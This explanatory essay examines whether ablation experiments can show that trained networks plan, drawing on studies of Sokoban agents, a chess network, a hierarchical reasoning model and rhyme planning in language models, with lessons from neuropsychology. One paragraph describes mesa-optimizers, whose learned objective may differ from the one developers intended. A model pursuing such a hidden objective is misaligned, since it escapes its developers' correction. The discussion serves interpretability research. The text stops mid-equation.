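# Ablation as evidence that a neural network has learned to plan

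## What planning, look-ahead and ablation mean

Ablation means removing part of a neural network, or overwriting that part's output, to see what changes. It resembles the study of brain lesions, in which scientists infer what a region does from the abilities an animal or patient loses when that region is damaged. Ablation is easy to do and repeat in a network, because a researcher can set chosen numbers to zero with a few lines of code and run the network again on the same puzzles.

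Ablation is one way researchers have tested whether a network that learned to pick good moves in a game has also learned to plan. They remove a part of the network that they suspect works out future moves, and if the network then solves fewer puzzles, they conclude that the part was planning. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They classed 59 of its 96 internal grids of numbers as storing its plan. When they wiped whatever those grids carried over from earlier steps, the solve rate (the share of levels solved) fell by 57.6%.

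A drop like that shows that the network needs the wiped information. That information may not be a plan, because at least four other things can lower the solve rate.

Ablation can lower performance through general damage, because the parts of a network depend heavily on each other and removing almost any sizeable part hurts. When Taufeeque and colleagues wiped the other 37 grids, which they classify as holding no long-term plan, the solve rate still fell by 10.5%. A drop of that size after some other ablation of this network would be very weak evidence of planning.

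Distribution shift is a subtler problem. The remaining parts take the removed part's output as their input, and they may never have received a block of zeros there in training. They can then produce nonsense that makes the network fail, regardless of what the removed part used to do. The Sokoban experimenters partly guarded against this by zeroing only the old value of each grid and then letting the network recompute the grid from a single observation, which kept the numbers closer to those that occur in training.

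A network also has to perceive the board and turn its internal result into a move. It needs the parts that do these jobs whether or not it plans. In the Sokoban network, eight of the grids mostly mark the positions of the targets, boxes and agent, and another eight hold only the next action on its way to the output. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in chess. They overwrote a chess network's internal activity one square at a time with activity from a slightly altered position. The effects were large at the altered square and, late in the computation, at the square where the best move lands. They call both results unsurprising because the altered square is the only place where the two inputs differ, and the landing square feeds the output directly.

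The rival explanation that is hardest to exclude is that the ablation removed a heuristic, a rule that picks an action from features of the present state without working out later states. Jenner and colleagues give the example of the knight fork, an attack on two pieces at once, which a network could learn to play purely by recognizing the pattern on the board. If a researcher removes the part of a network that detects forks, the network will solve fewer tactical puzzles, which are chosen because they seem to require foresight. The same drop would occur if that part had been calculating moves ahead.

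### Plans, look-ahead and search

Part of the disagreement about these networks comes from using "planning" for different abilities. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) pointed out that many definitions require a mechanism, explicit look-ahead with a model of the world, although one might care only about its effect, foresight. They settled on a behavioural standard, under which a planning agent should generalize across very many situations, learn from fairly little data and do better with more time to think. An ablation experiment concerns what a particular part does inside the network, so it needs definitions of the mechanism.

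Look-ahead is the weakest of these. A network looks ahead if it uses information about later actions or states to choose its present action. It might use only one fact about one later move.

A plan is a sequence of future actions represented inside the network. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, add two conditions for saying that a network "causally represents" a plan. Let $z_t$ be the network's internal state now, $s_k$ a possible state of the game at a later time $k$, and $a_k$ the action the agent takes then. First, a simple model $m$, such as a logistic regression, must be able to read $a_k$ out of $z_t$, given $s_k$, so that $a_k \approx m(z_t, s_k)$ on average. Second, if a researcher edits $z_t$ so that $m$ reads out a different plan, the agent must follow that plan. The model $m$ must be simple because a powerful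 enough model could itself compute the plan from any description of the board.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, use a stricter definition. They say an agent plans only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. The evaluation requirement distinguishes this definition from one that requires only a causally represented plan, but their evidence for evaluation is the weakest. They trained simple readouts to show the network's predicted push direction for each box, then displayed cases where the network first represented an obvious but blocked route and then replaced it with a longer one that works. These examples are persuasive but selected, and Bush and colleagues describe this evidence as qualitative.

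Search has an even stricter definition. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) define a search algorithm as one that generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the plan with the highest value. A network could have a plan without searching in this sense, for example by forming a single route and repairing it wherever it runs into a wall.

The two groups examined separately trained networks of the same design and reached different conclusions. Bush and colleagues saw a strong resemblance to parallel bidirectional search, with routes growing forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that their network does not search. They could not find any representation of how good each plan is, and the extra time the network needed on a level did not track the number of positions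 that A*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine there. They allowed that the network might be searching with a different heuristic from the one they gave A*. In follow-up work in 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues found that where two pieces of route conflict, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other. This slightly complicates their earlier conclusion because it is a kind of choice between alternatives, but the alternatives are only fragments of routes, and the strength of activation does not necessarily measure how well a plan would turn out.

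An ablation might be used to support three separate claims: that the network needs a part, that the part carries information about future moves, and that the network compares alternative futures. In real networks, one of these can be true without another. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme from the activity of several large language models at the end of a verse line, yet in all but one of the models they tested, overwriting that activity barely changed the rhyme. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) describe chess positions in which a network represents the winning line, and that line affects its output, but the network still plays another move.

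Much of the interest in the third claim comes from AI safety. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained system that is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches internally for possibilities that score well on some objective. The worry is that this learned objective may differ from the one the developers trained for. A network that merely stores one plan would probably fall outside the definition, and a network that runs on heuristics certainly would. A network that does search must score its candidates somewhere. Taufeeque and colleagues hope that learning how networks represent their objectives will help developers detect and correct such a mismatch.

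### The parts that researchers remove

A neural network computes in layers, each of which takes numbers from earlier layers and produces new ones. Weights are the numbers fixed by training, and activations are the numbers a layer produces for a particular input. The ablations described above overwrite activations and do not change the weights.

Convolutional networks suit images and boards because each layer applies the same small filters at every location. Each filter's output is called a channel, or feature map, and has one value for every square of the board. The "grids of numbers" in the Sokoban network are channels. One of them might have high values at the squares where the network is likely to push a box to the right.

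A recurrent network reuses its layers over time. It carries a set of activations, its hidden state, from one step to the next, so what it computed earlier can affect what it does later. One pass through the recurrent block is called a tick, and a network may run several ticks before each action. An experimenter can therefore remove some of the contents of the hidden state or some of the ticks.

Transformers, the design behind language models, process a sequence of positions in parallel. In a language model, each position holds a token, which is a word or part of a word. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes two alternating kinds of layer: MLP ("multi-layer perceptron") layers, which process information within each position, and attention layers, which move information between positions. Each attention layer contains several attention heads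 that work in parallel. For every pair of positions, a head computes a weight, called an attention entry, that sets how much information it moves from one to the other. The heads and MLP layers add their results to a running total at each position, called the residual stream. Overwriting the residual stream at one position therefore replaces everything that earlier layers have contributed there, while zeroing an attention entry only stops one head from moving information from one position to another.

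### The test systems

Sokoban is a puzzle on a grid with walls, boxes and targets. The agent moves up, down, left or right, and has to push every box onto a target. It can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a single move can make a level unsolvable. The standard levels have four boxes and an 8×8 playing area. For levels of any size, Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

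The network that made Sokoban a test case for learned planning is the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, which Guez and colleagues built at DeepMind. Its basic module is a ConvLSTM, a recurrent unit with a board-shaped hidden state and learned gates that control what the unit keeps and what it overwrites. DRC($D$, $N$) stacks $D$ of these modules and runs the whole stack for $N$ ticks before each action. If $i_t$ is the encoded picture of the board at step $t$, $s_t$ the hidden state and $f$ one pass through the stack, then

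$$s_t = f(f(\dots f(s_{t-1}, i_t) \dots, i_t), i_t),$$

with $f$ applied $N$ times. Most of the later research concerns DRC(3,3), which thus has nine layers of sequential computation per action and 32 channels in each of its three modules. It is small, with 1.29 million parameters in the open version that researchers at FAR.AI trained. It learned by model-free reinforcement learning: it improved by trial, error and reward, and nobody gave it a simulator of the game in which to try out moves. The original reached 99% on the standard test levels, ahead of several architectures with planning machinery built in.

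Leela Chess Zero is the strongest chess engine that relies on a neural network. It normally pairs the network with Monte Carlo tree search, a separate program that explores possible continuations. Jenner and colleagues discarded the search program and studied only the policy network, which takes a single position and returns a probability for every legal move. Any look-ahead therefore has to happen within one pass through the network. The network is a transformer with 15 layers, 24 attention heads per layer and 109 million parameters. Each of the 64 squares is one element of its input sequence, so researchers can examine the activations at a particular square, such as h4. The network computes a move's score from the final activations at two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands.

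This network rates above 2600 on the chess site Lichess even without search, but its strength alone is poor evidence of look-ahead. Sandmann and colleagues describe how training pushes the policy towards the proportions in which the tree search visited each move. The network learned to reproduce the results of a search, which it could in principle do with a very large stock of heuristics. Guez and colleagues had discussed a similar case, asking whether a definition of planning should include a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly.

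Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, introduced a small recurrent transformer, the HRM, that solves hard Sudokus, finds paths through 30×30 mazes and attempts the abstract grid puzzles of the ARC benchmark. It has 27 million parameters and trained on about 1,000 examples per task. It keeps two states, a fast low-level one, $z_L$, and a slow high-level one, $z_H$. With $x$ for the encoded puzzle, one cycle consists of $T$ updates of the fast state,

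$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L, z_H, x),$$

and then a single update of the slow one,

$$z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_H, z_L).$$

After $N$ cycles, the network computes its answer from $z_H$, which completes one segment. The network can run up to 16 segments on a puzzle, each starting from the final states of the previous one.

Wang and colleagues describe the high-level module as responsible for "slow, abstract planning". This is what they intended the module to do, and whether the trained module does it has to be tested. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, zeroed, froze and transplanted the two states and concluded that the HRM gradually refines a solution, with a division of labour that differs between Sudoku and mazes. The word "plan" also fits Sudoku less well than mazes, because a path through a maze is a sequence of moves, while a Sudoku grid has no order in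 time. An ablation on Sudoku can therefore show at most that a state holds part of a solution or that the network tries out and revises entries.

The usual test of planning in language models is a rhyming couplet. Lindsey and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line ending in "grab it", and the model produced a second line ending in "rabbit". It generates one token at a time and could produce the rhyme in two ways. It might improvise, writing whatever fits and selecting a rhyme only near the end of the line, or it might select "rabbit" before the second line begins and write towards it. In the second case the model would already represent "rabbit" at the line break, so experimenters intervene there. In the couplets that Ma and Rui used with open models, the rhyming word came on average eight tokens after the break. A model that plans the rhyme would represent a single future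 word at the break, which is much less than the route that a Sokoban agent needs.

### Why thinking steps raised the suspicion

People first suspected that the DRC plans because extra computation improved its play, not because of ablation. Guez and colleagues made trained networks take up to ten thinking steps at the start of each level, during which the network sees the same observation again and its action has no effect. They ran five networks on the same 5,000 medium-difficulty levels, and the solve rate rose by about 5 percentage points. A plain LSTM, which is recurrent but lacks the board-shaped state, did not improve in this way. Taufeeque and colleagues later measured a similar gain in their own DRC(3,3), 4.7 points from six thinking steps, with a slight decline beyond sixteen.

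The result is suggestive of planning because the board does not change during a thinking step, so the network receives no new information. The extra step would help a network that was still working out a route, but not one that simply matched the board to a stored response.

The network could still be relying on heuristics, however. Extra ticks make it deeper in effect, and a deeper network can compute more complicated features of the present board, so it might play better without ever representing a later move. The follow-up studies make this less likely without ruling it out. Taufeeque and colleagues looked at the levels that the network solves with six thinking steps but fails without them. When it failed, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early, like a player who takes the nearest gain and blocks the rest of the level. The levels that needed more thinking steps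 also tended to have longer solutions. Bush and colleagues gave their network five thinking steps (fifteen ticks) and found that their readout of its future moves became steadily more accurate over those steps.

Early in a level, the trained agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching anything, even though each step slightly reduces its reward. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the network take six thinking steps at the start, about 75% of these early circles disappeared, which suggests that the circling had given the network extra time to compute.

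Thinking steps leave the network intact and give every part of it more time at once, so the gain from them doesn't show which process benefits. The gain could come from the channels that seem to hold the route, from those that register the walls and boxes, or from both. Ablation can distinguish these possibilities if the experimenter has worked out beforehand what result to expect under each.

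## Deciding what result would count as evidence of planning

Removing a large part of a network nearly always lowers its solve rate, so a researcher who predicts only a drop will probably see one whether or not the network plans. It is better to predict which types of problem will show the largest drop. If a part performs look-ahead, removing it should lower the solve rate more on problems that need look-ahead than on equally hard problems that do not.

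This prediction is a difference between two drops. Let $p_L$ be the intact network's solve rate on look-ahead problems and $p_L'$ its solve rate on them after the ablation. Let $p_C$ and $p_C'$ be the same two rates for the control problems, which are equally hard but do not need look-ahead. The selective effect is

$$S = (p_L - p_L') - (p_C - p_C').$$

If the intact network solves 80% of each group, and the ablated one solves 50% of the look-ahead problems and 70% of the controls, then $S$ is 30 − 10 = 20 percentage points. Under the look-ahead hypothesis, $S$ should be clearly above zero. General damage alone should leave it near zero, provided the groups are equally hard.

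Psychologists have long used this comparison to study people. *Some problems in the study of differences in cognitive processes* (Baron and Treiman, 1980) describes researchers who give two groups an experimental task that is sensitive to some ability and a control task that measures everything else the experimental task depends on. They call the result a differential deficit. In an ablation experiment, the intact and ablated networks take the place of the two groups.

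The researcher has to sort the problems into a look-ahead group and a control group before seeing any ablation results. In Sokoban, a solver program could check whether pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target makes the level unsolvable. Levels with this trap would form the look-ahead group. There is some reason to expect the network to need look-ahead on them, because the network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied tended to push its first box onto a target too early on levels where it needed more time. The controls would have no such trap but would be hard for other reasons, such as an unusual arrangement of walls. This sorting still assumes that the network needs look-ahead to avoid the traps, when it might have learned to recognize common ones without looking ahead.

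$S$ is also noisier than a single drop, because it combines four measured rates. With 500 levels in each group and solve rates near 50%, its standard error is about 4.5 points if the four measurements are independent, so a true effect of 5 points would be hard to distinguish from zero. Running both versions of the network on the same levels usually reduces the error, as does using more levels. Boxoban, the public collection of Sokoban levels that Guez and colleagues released, has 50,000 medium-difficulty test levels.

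### When the answer depends on the scale

Researchers often skip the matching and compare easy levels with hard ones, assuming that the hard ones need more look-ahead. Suppose an ablation produces these results:

| Levels | Intact | Ablated | Loss in points | Loss in log odds | Share of solved levels lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 90% | 9 | 2.40 | 9% |
| Hard | 50% | 30% | 20 | 0.85 | 40% |

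In percentage points, the hard levels lose more, and $S$ is +11. In log odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, the easy levels lose more. They fall from 4.60 to 2.20, while the hard levels fall from 0 to −0.85, so $S$ is −1.55. The same four numbers therefore support the look-ahead hypothesis when measured in percentage points and count against it when measured in log odds.

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, explained that psychologists care about the probability of a correct response only as a sign of some underlying process, so they have to specify how the process maps onto the probability. Similarly, researchers interpreting an ablation have to specify how general damage to the network would affect its performance on levels of different difficulty.

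General damage might lower the log odds of success by the same amount on every level. Damage that took the hard levels from 50% to 30% would then take the easy ones from 99% to 97.7%. The hard levels would lose 20 points and the easy ones 1.3, even if the ablation had nothing to do with look-ahead. By this standard, the easy levels in the table lost far more than general damage can explain, so the removed part seems to matter more for them.

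General damage might instead make the network fail a fixed share of the levels it would have solved, for example by causing an occasional disastrous push at random. If that share were 10%, the success rate would fall from 99% to about 89% on easy levels and from 50% to 45% on hard ones. The success rate on hard levels in the table fell much further than that, so under this assumption the data support a selective effect on hard levels. It is hard to know which assumption is closer to the truth for a real network.

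Rohrer and Arslan (2021) show a similar reversal in simulated data on a company's mentoring programme. Mentoring cuts the share of employees who quit from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote staff and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site staff. The effect is larger for on-site staff in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4) but larger for remote staff in log odds (1.46 against 0.59). They argue that the right scale depends on the decision the company has to make. If it wants to prevent as many resignations as possible, it should use percentage points. A researcher asking how a network works has no such decision to guide the choice, so their other recommendation, to report the result on every justifiable scale, is more useful here. If $S$ has one sign in percentage points and the opposite sign in log odds, the experiment has not shown a selective effect.

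Matched baselines remove most of the problem. Suppose the intact network solves the same share $p$ of both groups, and the ablated network solves fewer of the look-ahead problems than of the controls, so that $p_L' < p_C'$. Then for any scale $f$ that rises with the solve rate,

$$f(p) - f(p_L') > f(p) - f(p_C').$$

The scale still affects the size of the selective effect, but not its sign. In the earlier example, where both groups start at 80%, accuracy falls more on the look-ahead problems in both percentage points (30 against 10) and log odds (1.39 against 0.54).

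The baselines have to be truly equal for this to work. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call a difference between two effects "removable" if some change of scale can abolish it. They class results with one matched pair of conditions as "borderline nonremovable", because the conclusion depends on an equality that is hard to establish. A test that finds no significant difference between two baselines may have had too little data. Psychologists seldom have firmer results than this. Of the 66 significant interactions they found in one year of a journal on ageing, Wagenmakers and colleagues classed only four as nonremovable.

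Matching two groups of levels by solve rate can mislead when the rates are near 100%. The network might solve about 99% of both groups, but one by a wide margin and the other only just. An ablation will then hurt performance on the second group more, whatever the removed part did. Baseline solve rates of perhaps 60% to 85% leave room for such differences to show and for the rate to fall without reaching zero.

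Groups of levels should match in their whole distribution of difficulty, as well as in their average. In 1973, the psychologists Chapman and Chapman advised researchers to match tasks on this distribution and on reliability, using data from unimpaired people only. Suppose the intact network solves each level in one group 80% of the time, while in another group it always solves four fifths of the levels and never solves the rest. Both groups average 80%, but general damage that lowers the log odds of success by 0.85 would reduce the first group's average to about 63% and barely affect the second's. A researcher can check for such differences by running the intact network several times on each level, if it chooses actions randomly, or by running several separately trained copies. It is best to match the groups on one set of runs and measure the baselines on another, because levels that a network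 solved by luck in the first set will tend to look harder in the second.

The choice of score can also hide an ablation's effect. In a maze, for example, a network can still label most cells correctly after an ablation has destroyed the path. Researchers who make a prediction about planning should therefore specify whether they will score whole solutions or parts of them.

### Double dissociation

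A selective effect with matched baselines is better evidence than a plain drop in performance, but it can arise without any part that specializes in look-ahead. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of a person with a damaged knee who walks normally but cannot run well. Running puts more strain on the knee than walking does, but the knee does not specialize in running. Look-ahead problems might likewise put more strain on something the network uses for every problem, such as its means of moving information across the board.

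Neuropsychologists try to exclude this explanation by finding a second patient with the opposite pattern. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, illustrates the method with two people with acquired reading disorders. One, KT, could read every regular word and invented word on a test but only 47% of irregular words. The other, WB, could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. A large gap between one patient's scores on two tasks is a single dissociation, and opposite gaps in two patients form a double dissociation. Neuropsychologists have traditionally inferred from a double dissociation that the brain has separate modules for the two tasks and that each patient has damage to a different one. A difference in difficulty cannot easily explain both patients, because if irregular words were simply harder, WB should have lost them first.

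In an ablation experiment, the two patients become two copies of one network. Copy $A$ lacks the suspected planning part, and copy $B$ lacks some other part. The strongest result would be

$$p_L^A < p_L^B \quad \text{and} \quad p_C^A > p_C^B,$$

so that copy $A$ is worse at the look-ahead problems and copy $B$ is worse at the controls.

If copy $A$ does better on controls than on look-ahead problems and copy $B$ does the reverse, that would not be enough. When one copy is worse at both, the pattern may be what Bullinaria calls a resource artefact. Both kinds of problem may depend on a single resource. As damage increases, performance on one kind may drop early and then level off, while performance on the other holds up for longer and then collapses. Which kind the network solves better would then depend only on the amount of damage. The stricter pattern rules this out, provided that having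 more of the resource never makes performance worse.

The stricter pattern also avoids the trouble with scales. Each inequality compares two ablations on the same problems, so no rescaling of the solve rate can reverse it, and the two groups of problems don't have to be equally hard. This protection doesn't extend to the Sokoban results in which removing plan channels did far more harm than removing the others, because those results compare two sets of channels but not two kinds of problem.

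### Plaut's network without modules

The inference from a double dissociation to separate modules has a well-known counterexample. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, analysed a network that pronounces written words through their meanings. Plaut and Shallice (1991) had introduced the network in *Effects of Word Abstractness in a Connectionist Model of Deep Dyslexia* to study patients who read concrete words better than abstract ones, or occasionally the reverse. The patient PW read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract words, while CAV read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones.

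The network learned 20 concrete and 20 abstract words, in pairs that differ by one letter, such as "rope" and "role". It represents each meaning as a set of active features out of 98. Concrete words have 18.2 active features on average, while abstract words have only 4.7. Activity passes from the letters through a layer of intermediate units to the meaning units. A group of "clean-up" units exchanges activity with the meaning units and moves a rough pattern towards the nearest learned meaning.

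When the experimenters removed connections between the letters and the intermediate units, the network lost more abstract words than concrete ones. When they severely damaged the connections to the clean-up units, it lost more concrete words. Both kinds of word pass through both sets of connections, although these results alone might suggest that the network has a separate module for each kind. Concrete words have richer patterns of features, so they make more use of the clean-up units, while abstract words depend more on getting the right pattern from the letters in the first place.

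Bullinaria replies that this is mostly a dispute over the word "module", because the two sets of connections do contribute differently to the two kinds of word, and the double dissociation detected that difference. This seems right, but it doesn't justify naming each set of connections after the words most impaired by its removal. A double dissociation in Sokoban would similarly show that two parts of the network contribute differently to two groups of levels, without showing that either part plans. The groups might differ in how much look-ahead they require, but if the levels with traps also had more boxes near walls, a part that detects walls could produce the same result.

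Chance can produce double dissociations too. Malharin and colleagues trained ten copies of a simpler network, with only letter units and meaning units, and randomly damaged ten copies of each. When they removed connections between letter and meaning units, most of the 100 damaged networks did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage from 10% to 80%, some did worse on concrete words. Damage to the connections among the meaning units almost always hurt concrete words more. Part of the asymmetry could come from the scoring, which measured the distance between the network's output and the correct pattern for each word, because a word with more features may have more room for error on that measure.

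The mixed results from random damage to one set of connections are the more worrying finding for ablation research. A neuropsychologist who examined one network from each extreme would see a double dissociation, although both had the same kind and amount of damage. Juola and Plunkett (2000) reached a similar conclusion in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, using a network with a single mechanism, where the apparent dissociations were just the tails of a bell curve. A researcher who removes each of several hundred attention heads in turn, then reports the two with the most opposite effects, is also choosing from the tails. The researcher can guard against this by naming the two heads in advance, or by finding them with one set of problems and testing them on another.

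Small networks are especially prone to these accidents. Bullinaria reports that double dissociations in networks without separate pathways turned into single ones as he and Nick Chater made the networks larger. In a small network, one unit can contribute so much to an output that it acts as a module by itself. He estimates that avoiding this can take tens or even hundreds of times as many internal units as the task requires. The networks in planning research are much larger than his, but their tasks are also much harder, so they may still be too small to avoid this problem.

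### Parts that are needed for only one task

Plaut's network is an artificial case that its designers could inspect. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the same kind of reasoning to a machine that engineers understand completely. They simulated the 6502, a chip with 3,510 transistors used in several early home computers, while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started.

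Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some transistors, however, were necessary for only one game, because that game depends on an operation that the others don't need. These transistors implement simple operations, such as adding binary digits, and have no function specific to any game. Jonas and Kording therefore call it "grossly misleading" to follow the usual logic and conclude that they are Donkey Kong transistors or Space Invaders transistors.

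The analogy with a trained network is imperfect because people designed the chip for general use, whereas training could produce parts that specialize in look-ahead. The test was also crude, since it recorded only whether a game started. Still, the study shows that removing a part with a very general job can abolish one task and leave the others intact. In the DRC, a channel that carries signals over long distances might likewise be necessary only on levels with traps, without representing any future move.

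Jonas and Kording suggest that their experiment would have been more informative if they could have isolated one function, for instance by making the chip repeat a single arithmetic operation. A Sokoban researcher could approach this by building pairs of levels that differ in one wall, placed so that pushing the nearest box first makes one level unsolvable but is harmless in the other. Both levels would then have the same distances, clutter and number of boxes. However, the intact network may solve the harmless version much more often, which would make the baselines unequal again. A sensible compromise is to test the prediction both on these pairs and on groups of levels with matched solve rates, since the two designs have different weaknesses.

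If part of a network performs look-ahead, removing it should also hurt performance on several kinds of look-ahead problem. If removing it hurts performance on levels where a box can block a corridor but not on levels where the order of the targets matters, the part probably does something narrower than general look-ahead.

### How the choice of problems can build in the result

Labels such as "medium" and "hard" in a test set may not identify the levels that need planning. In Boxoban, for example, the easy levels, also called unfiltered, come straight from a level generator. To make the medium set, Guez and colleagues trained a DRC(1,1), the smallest version of the network, and reset its memory at every step. This agent solved about 95% of the easy set. They then generated new levels and kept those that it failed ten times.

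Suppose a researcher wipes the hidden state of a larger DRC before every action and finds a big drop in performance on medium levels but a small one on easy levels. This difference would mostly reflect how the levels were chosen, even though it looks like a selective effect on problems that need planning. The medium levels were included because an agent without memory failed them, and the same agent solved nearly all the easy ones. The result would show that memory helps on these levels, but not whether the memory holds a plan or the partial results of some other long computation.

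The filter is also imprecise. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a level would fail it ten times in a row about 35% of the time, so the medium set must include levels that the memoryless agent can sometimes solve.

The DRC's gain from thinking steps was also measured on medium levels, since the easy set would have left almost no room for improvement. An agent with very little computation per action had already failed on these medium levels, which made them more likely to show a gain from extra computation. The gain on Sokoban levels in general is probably smaller.

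To build the hard set, Guez and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) on easy and medium levels until it solved around 85%, then collected 3,332 medium levels that it failed ten times. The set therefore reflects the weaknesses of one trained network, and most later studies use networks of the same design. Its levels may need deeper look-ahead, or they may contain patterns that this design handles badly for other reasons. It is safer to stay within one set and use a solver to divide its levels, for example into those with and without a fatal first push. All the levels have then passed the same filter, but the researcher still has to match the two groups' baselines.

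Selecting problems that the network solves creates a different bias. Jenner and colleagues, for example, kept only chess puzzles that the full network solved and a weaker one failed. This is reasonable, since a network that misses the winning line may not represent it at all. But the intact network then scores 100% by construction, so ablation cannot raise its accuracy.

If the researcher keeps only the puzzles that the network originally solved, even a harmless change will look harmful. A network might solve 600 of 1,000 puzzles, and a small disturbance might make it fail 30 of those but solve 30 others that it used to fail. Its overall accuracy would still be 60%, but its accuracy on the 600 puzzles that the researcher kept would fall from 100% to 95%.

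Applying the same filter to the control puzzles removes some of this bias from $S$, but not all of it if the network solved the look-ahead puzzles by narrower margins. Scoring the log odds of the correct move helps, because the log odds can rise or fall on a puzzle the network already solves. The researcher can also run the ablation on the puzzles the filter discarded and count how many the network then solves.

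## Training a network without recurrence and comparing it

To test whether recurrence lets a network plan, a researcher can leave the trained network unchanged, train a second network without recurrence on the same problems, and compare their solve rates. Machine-learning papers often call this an ablation study too, although the second network has its own weights and may solve the problems in a completely different way.

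The two methods answer different questions. Let $\theta$ be the weights of the trained network, $P(\theta)$ its solve rate and $P(\theta^-)$ the solve rate of the same network after an ablation. Let $\phi$ be the weights of a separate network trained without the part. Then

$$\text{ablation drop} = P(\theta) - P(\theta^-), \qquad \text{retraining gap} = P(\theta) - P(\phi).$$

The ablation drop measures how much this trained network depends on the part, and the retraining gap measures how much worse a network performs if it learns the task without that part. Either can be large while the other is near zero.

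The DRC, for example, has a shortcut that summarizes each channel over the whole board and feeds the summary back in at the next tick, so information can cross the board quickly. When Guez and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) without this shortcut, it learned much more slowly at first but reached the same final performance, so the retraining gap was about zero. An ordinary DRC may still rely heavily on the shortcut, because it had the shortcut throughout training.

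Neuroscientists have found the same discrepancy in animals. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) compared suddenly silencing a brain area with permanently removing it. Temporarily silencing the motor cortex of rats severely degraded movements they had learned, but rats with permanent lesions there recovered the same skill. The pattern was similar for courtship song in songbirds. Silencing an area called Nif disturbed a downstream area that controls song, but after a permanent lesion to Nif this disturbance faded within days.

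Suddenly silencing a brain area resembles ablating part of a network, and the disturbance downstream resembles distribution shift. An experimenter who had only silenced these areas might have concluded that the skills depend on them. But even when a skill survives a lesion, the area may still have contributed to it beforehand. *Light Up the Brain*, a review of methods for controlling neurons with light, warns that compensation after a motor cortex lesion can obscure what the area normally does. *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion techniques, describes two areas that can each trigger rapid eye movements. Animals recover from the permanent loss of either area, but not of both.

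A network trained from scratch without a part can compensate for its absence more thoroughly than a recovering animal, because it never came to rely on that part. A compromise is to remove the part from the trained network and then continue training. If the solve rate returns after a small fraction of the original training, the other parts probably only had to adjust to the missing input. If recovery takes nearly as long as the original training, the network has probably learned a new solution.

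### The original comparison in Sokoban

Guez and colleagues applied this method to learned planning. They trained several kinds of network on Sokoban for a billion steps of play and tested them on the standard levels. DRC(3,3) solved 99% of them. A ResNet, which is a deep convolutional network with shortcuts around its layers, solved 96%, and a plain convolutional network (CNN) solved 92%. A flat LSTM, whose memory is not laid out like the board, solved 74%.

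It is tempting to read the three points between the DRC and the ResNet as the value of recurrence, and the 25 points between the DRC and the flat LSTM as the value of a board-shaped memory. However, each network differs from the DRC in several ways at once:

| Network | Parameters | Sequential computation per action | Ticks per action | Numbers carried between actions | Standard levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
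| DRC(3,3) | 1.29 million | 9 module passes | 3 | 19,200 | 99% |
| DRC(9,1) | about 2.2 million | 9 module passes | 1 | 57,600 | similar to DRC(3,3) |
| DRC(1,9) | 0.99 million | 9 module passes | 9 | 6,400 | below DRC(3,3) |
| DRC(1,1) | 0.99 million | 1 module pass | 1 | 6,400 | below DRC(3,3) |
| ResNet | 3.07 million | 27 convolutional layers | none | 0 | 96% |
| CNN | 2.09 million | fewer convolutional layers | none | 0 | 92% |
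| Flat LSTM(3,3) | 2.15 million | 9 module passes | 3 | 1,200 | 74% |

The parameter counts for the ResNet, DRC(3,3) and DRC(1,1) come from the replication by Taufeeque and colleagues. They learned from Guez and colleagues that some of the original counts were typographical errors, perhaps including the 52.6 million listed for the ResNet. The counts for the CNN and the flat LSTM are the original ones and so are less certain. The DRC(9,1) count is an estimate that assumes each extra module adds about 149,000 parameters, as in the replication.

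A single comparison with the flat LSTM can be misleading because it differs from DRC(3,3) in more than the shape of its memory. The flat LSTM carries a sixteenth as many numbers between actions, and it compresses its representation of the board into 200 numbers before the recurrent part receives it. Either limit could explain its poor result.

DRC(9,1) is a better-controlled variant. It runs nine different modules once each per action, while DRC(3,3) runs three modules three times each. On the standard levels, DRC(9,1) learned more slowly at first but ended at about the same solve rate. When Guez and colleagues trained both networks on medium levels, DRC(9,1) again started more slowly but finished ahead, with 94% against 91.5%. DRC(1,9), which runs one module nine times, did worse than either on the standard levels. Running the same modules repeatedly for each action is therefore not necessary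 for good play, and a network with more distinct modules can do better.

It would be wrong to conclude that recurrence is unnecessary, because DRC(9,1) still has it. With one tick per action, the update is

$$s_t = f(s_{t-1}, i_t) = f(f(s_{t-2}, i_{t-1}), i_t),$$

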